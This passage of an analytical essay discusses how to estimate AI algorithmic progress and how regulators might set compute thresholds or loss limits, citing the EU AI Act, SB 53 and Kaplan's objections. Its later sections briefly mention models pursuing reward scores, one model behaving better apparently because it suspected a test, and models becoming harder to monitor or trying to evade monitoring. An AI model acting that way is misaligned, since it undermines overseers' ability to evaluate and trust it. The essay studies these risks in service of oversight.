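The second calculation holds compute at the 2025 level. The company trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and 10^25 FLOP, and looks up its performance on the 2025 curve. The old recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5×. This is lower than the first result because some of the new techniques are scale-dependent and help less in the smaller run.

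Both answers are correct, but for different purposes. The first describes what the company gained at the scale it used. The second is the better guide to progress if compute stops growing, which is the case that matters to Davidson, who asks whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice. In another invented example, a technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If its advantage grows steadily between those scales, a threefold increase in compute raises the savings factor by only about 13%. The next year, both recipes include the technique, so comparing the new recipe with last year's does not keep counting an old idea as new progress, whereas a regression on dates can.

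If the yearly gap between 3.3× and 2.5× persisted for five years, however, the first calculation would give a total gain of about 410× and the second about 98×.

The second calculation is also safer because it requires less extrapolation, an advantage unrelated to scale dependence. The first calculation relies on the 2025 curve holding up to 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute of the largest 2025 model, while the second extends the curve to only 2.5 times that model's compute. The second does require an extra training run with a third of the compute of the 2026 model, although a company could make both comparisons with less compute at smaller scales.

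### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders could repeat the first calculation only if a company published the old recipe's results at several amounts of compute, along with the new model's compute and its result on the same test. The second calculation also requires the new recipe's result at the old amount of compute. OpenAI's published loss curve provides only part of this data, because it shows results by date and omits compute.

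A company that keeps its training compute secret could publish only the two ratios, 3.3× and 2.5× in the example. That would be useful, but outsiders would have to trust the calculation, and company figures do not always measure what they appear to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that part of this may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their peak speed that it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then raise the share back to 60%, the company might record a gain of 1.5×, although each training run still takes as many operations as before.

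A useful disclosure would therefore count operations rather than dollars or days, and state whether the total includes reinforcement learning and the compute used for any teacher model. Reinforcement learning matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says this stage has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, but that there is little data on how it scales.

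Several researchers want such data for the same reason as Davidson. GovAI's paper on accelerating AI progress describes better figures on frontier models' efficiency as essential. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also discusses the case for making companies' internal data public.

Companies could nearly remove the lag by comparing their own recipes every year. A comparison of a company's recipes from December 2025 and December 2026 would measure progress over a period centred on June 2026, and quarterly comparisons would bring the reference date to within about six weeks of the latest recipe. But companies would choose whether to release the figures, and could hold back a bad year or publish whichever ratio suited them. Without disclosure, outsiders' estimates can refer to a date within about two years of the present, but only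 if they rely on Scher's noisy lines or on a price series that measures something other than training.

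## Carrying an old estimate forward to set a compute threshold

Suppose that at the end of 2023 the best developers needed 10^25 FLOP to train a model with a capability that worries a regulator, and the regulator set its threshold there. By the end of 2026, better algorithms and data have reduced the compute needed. To keep covering the same capability, the regulator has to divide the old threshold by the efficiency gained since:

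new threshold = old threshold / (yearly efficiency factor)^(years since)

At 3× a year, the gain over three years is 27×, so the threshold falls to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But the latest version of that estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. Ho's newer best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The last column of the table shows how long a training run at the new threshold would take on a single chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what a good data-centre chip from 2023 achieves in training.

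| Assumed yearly factor | Gain over three years | Equivalent threshold (FLOP) | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 3 × 10^24 | 235 years |
| 2× | 8× | 1.3 × 10^24 | 99 years |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 29 years |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^22 | 9.5 months |
| 50× | 125,000× | 8 × 10^19 | 2.3 days |
| 64× | 262,000× | 4 × 10^19 | 26 hours |

If algorithmic progress were 1.5× a year, the regulator would still only have to supervise organisations that own or rent large numbers of chips, but at 64× it would have to supervise anyone who can run one chip for about a day.

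### Why the range widens

An error in the assumed rate compounds with each year the estimate is carried forward. The thresholds for annual rates of 1.5× and 64× differ by a factor of 43 after one year, about 1,800 after two and 78,000 after three. An error in the starting level changes every threshold by the same factor, however many years have passed. If the true figure for 2023 was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, every threshold in the table is half what it should be.

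Even this range is too narrow for a forecast, because the 95% interval describes the average pace over 2012–2023 and the regulator needs the pace over 2024–2026. A century of records can establish a town's average yearly rainfall to within a few per cent, but next year's rainfall may still differ from that average by 30%.

Suppose the long-run average is known to be exactly 3× a year, but the yearly factor over a three-year period typically differs from it by a factor of 1.5 (an invented figure) in either direction. The threshold would then typically be off by a factor of 1.5^3, or about 3.4. A 95% forecast interval would run from about 3 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the confidence interval for the average has zero width.

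The old estimate also describes the wrong years, since its reference date is 2018 or early 2019, about seven years before the middle of the period the regulator cares about. If the pace rose to 10× a year at the start of 2024, the right threshold is 10^22 FLOP, 37 times lower than the one based on 3× a year. In that case, more data from before 2024 would make the regulator more confident in the 3× estimate without correcting the error.

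### Thresholds in law

The 10^25 FLOP in the example is also the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities, and crossing it now has practical consequences. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The law takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

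As adopted in 2024, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but it sets no formula for turning either kind of improvement into a new number and no standard for how certain the evidence must be.

The 2024 text also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The carry-forward calculation holds the capability fixed, so it applies only if the Commission wants to keep covering capabilities that were advanced in 2023. If it wants to single out the leading models of the day, growth in the largest training runs could be a reason to raise the threshold, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

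California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the models took far less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the FLOP count includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter replies that, because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

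This is better evidence about the 10^26 threshold than any regression could supply, because it concerns one company's current efficiency and doesn't require carrying an estimated rate forward. It may also lead to another revision of the rates, because McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If a trend line joins an old model to one released two years later, and the compute estimate for the newer model is three times too high, the line understates the yearly efficiency factor by 1.7×.

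IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, McCandlish expects the threshold to affect it more than them, and considers that reasonable. A tenfold cut offsets about 25 months of progress at 3× a year, 12 months at 10× and seven months at 50×. The new threshold could therefore be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it, or it could last two years, depending on the rate of progress.

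### Proposals to cap compute

Plans for international limits on AI depend even more on these rates, because they would restrict training above a threshold rather than just regulate it. The rates that Barnett cites range from 3× to 60× a year. After three years, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the lowest rate and 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP at the highest.

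backslashN sees a more basic problem for Plan A, a proposed regime that would allow companies to publish their algorithms. Its reasoning was that inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models already need less than 10^26 FLOP, the date when an unmonitored cluster is large enough may be close.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit that doesn't require converting operations into capability. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the share spent on making models more capable would be capped, for example at 15%. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use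 it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposed international agreement, Plan S.

Efficiency growth still determines how long such a cap matters. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. The company would regain the lost effective compute in about 16 months if its efficiency kept rising at 3× a year, or in less than eight months at 10× a year. The cap would presumably also slow efficiency gains by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, so the true times should be longer.

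### The two possible errors

A threshold that is too high misses capable models. For example, McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

A threshold that is too low covers harmless models. A threshold of 4 × 10^19 FLOP is in the middle of the range used by most models in Ho and colleagues' data, and nobody thought those models needed supervision. It would cover the same kind of model today, because a threshold measures how many operations a developer used, not how well the developer used them. Even a perfectly restated threshold has this defect. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a developer who uses 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP with a training recipe from 2023 gets a model with a twenty-seventh of the effective compute the regulator is worried about, but still has to comply.

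The harm from setting a threshold too high or too low depends on what rules apply above it. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it, so both errors can be partly corrected. A treaty that bans training above a cap has no such flexibility unless its drafters add it, and a cap set far too low would stop much ordinary research.

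If a regulator can judge how bad a tenfold error is in each direction, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of factors of ten, the best threshold is a particular percentile of the regulator's beliefs about the true equivalent. For example, if missing capable models is nine times as bad as catching harmless ones, the regulator should accept only a 10% chance that the threshold is too high. This calculation requires a credible interval, because a confidence interval doesn't give the probability of any rate. The next table uses Ho's credible interval, with 10× as the median and a symmetrical spread on a logarithmic scale.

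| Cost of a threshold too high, relative to one too low | Acceptable chance that it is too high | Yearly factor to assume | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 5.8× | 5 × 10^22 |
| Equal | 50% | 10× | 10^22 |
| Twice | 33% | 17× | 2 × 10^21 |
| Nine times | 10% | 50× | 8 × 10^19 |

Assuming proportional costs understates the costs in the lower rows. Small training runs are far more common than large ones, so each further cut to the threshold would bring in more models than the last. A regulator with a fixed staff would have less time to review each model and might miss the dangerous ones among thousands of notifications.

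### Fast end, centre or schedule

There is a reasonable case for acting on the fast end of the interval, because a regulator can exempt a harmless model but cannot undo the training of a dangerous one. The relevant rate for a fixed capability is also the rate of catch-up progress. At the 20× a year in the forecast MIRI published, the threshold would be about 10^21 FLOP after three years.

The fastest rates of progress probably cannot continue for three years at a fixed capability. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 75× a year at first and by 4.7× a year two years later. If training compute followed the same pattern, slowing steadily over two years and then holding at 4.7×, the three-year gain would be about 1,700×, not the 420,000× that comes from cubing 75. Scale-dependent innovations are another reason to expect a slowdown, since they help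 less as the threshold moves down to smaller training runs.

The upper limit of the estimated rate of progress also depends on the quality of the data. Ho and colleagues' pooled interval reached 256× a year because some formulas gave absurd results in some resamples. A regulator who always followed the upper limit would tighten the rules whenever worse data raised it.

A threshold based on a central estimate depends heavily on which estimate is used, since 3× and 10× give thresholds 37 times apart. For a law that counts all training compute, the 3× estimate is hard to defend because it covers only pre-training and an earlier period. Ho's 10× covers the right quantity but rests on one researcher's judgement.

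A fixed schedule would commit the regulator to cutting the threshold every year, say by a factor of three, with a correction when evidence arrives. Developers could plan for it. If the true rate of progress were 10× a year, the threshold would be 3.3 times too high after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three, so the value of the schedule depends on how soon the correction comes.

The regulator could correct the threshold each year without waiting for a new estimate of the rate. It would look for the least compute with which any developer had reached the reference capability, and restart the calculation from there. Ho's range of 2× to 50× would then compound for only one year, so its ends would differ by a factor of 25 instead of about 16,000. This seems the best of the options, and it would make the exact rate in the schedule less important. But the regulator would learn about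 a model only after someone had trained it. It would also need developers' own compute records, because the lowest of many outside estimates tends to be the one with the largest error.

### Limits on loss

Pachocki suggested in November that developers limit the result of training instead of the compute. A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, so a limit on loss accounts for both. It can be set without estimating an efficiency factor and does not need to be updated as algorithms improve.

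*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

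A rate is still useful for predicting when a limit will matter, and an error in the prediction doesn't make the limit wrong. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At 0.05 a year, which is closer to the average since 2022, it would take about eight months to reach 0.70 and a year to reach 0.68.

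A limit that applies to several companies requires the same test for all of them. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove that difference if both companies used the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

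### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, but on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

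Larsen and colleagues accept the point, and even find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They reply that this makes a loss limit incomplete, but is no reason to reject it if other limits can follow.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the limit. Gaming a benchmark usually means making a model look better than it is, but here a developer would want its model to look worse, which is easier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do it, such as changing how training updates shrink near the end of pre-training or adding other objectives to next-token prediction. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by accepting a worse one if reinforcement learning can still produce a good product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example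 of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity.

Auditors would notice a missing Z. For subtler cases, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover hidden ability with some extra training. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test set would be easy.

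The third objection is that a limit on pre-training could encourage riskier training. Companies might use smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of what its developer wants. Kaplan supports this with results from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79, and then 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

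This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most aware that it might be in a test. There is also a risk on the other side, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve too, and judges heavy reinforcement learning the greater danger.

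### Progress that builds up under a limit

A loss limit would stop developers from training better base models, but they could keep finding more efficient methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that others could steal this unused progress, or that the company could use it all at once if the limit ended. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute for the same reason.

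The efficiency estimate then matters again, because after a year at the limit, a company could immediately train with 3× the effective compute if its methods had improved 3×, or 10× if they had improved 10×. If loss falls as the twentieth root of compute, as in Ho and colleagues' older data, the company's loss would fall from 0.70 to about 0.66 in the first case and about 0.62 in the second. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because a delay can be worthwhile even if companies later make up part of the lost progress, but they would prefer to restrict research on pre-training algorithms as well.

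Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of capability after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He would also test whether models can evade monitoring and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. A capability limit would cover reinforcement learning, and a company could not easily fake a low score without making its product worse. The limit would have to specify the exact version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's version in November and 179.4 on Anthropic's internal version, so a limit of 175 would have allowed the model on Epoch AI's scale but barred it on Anthropic's.
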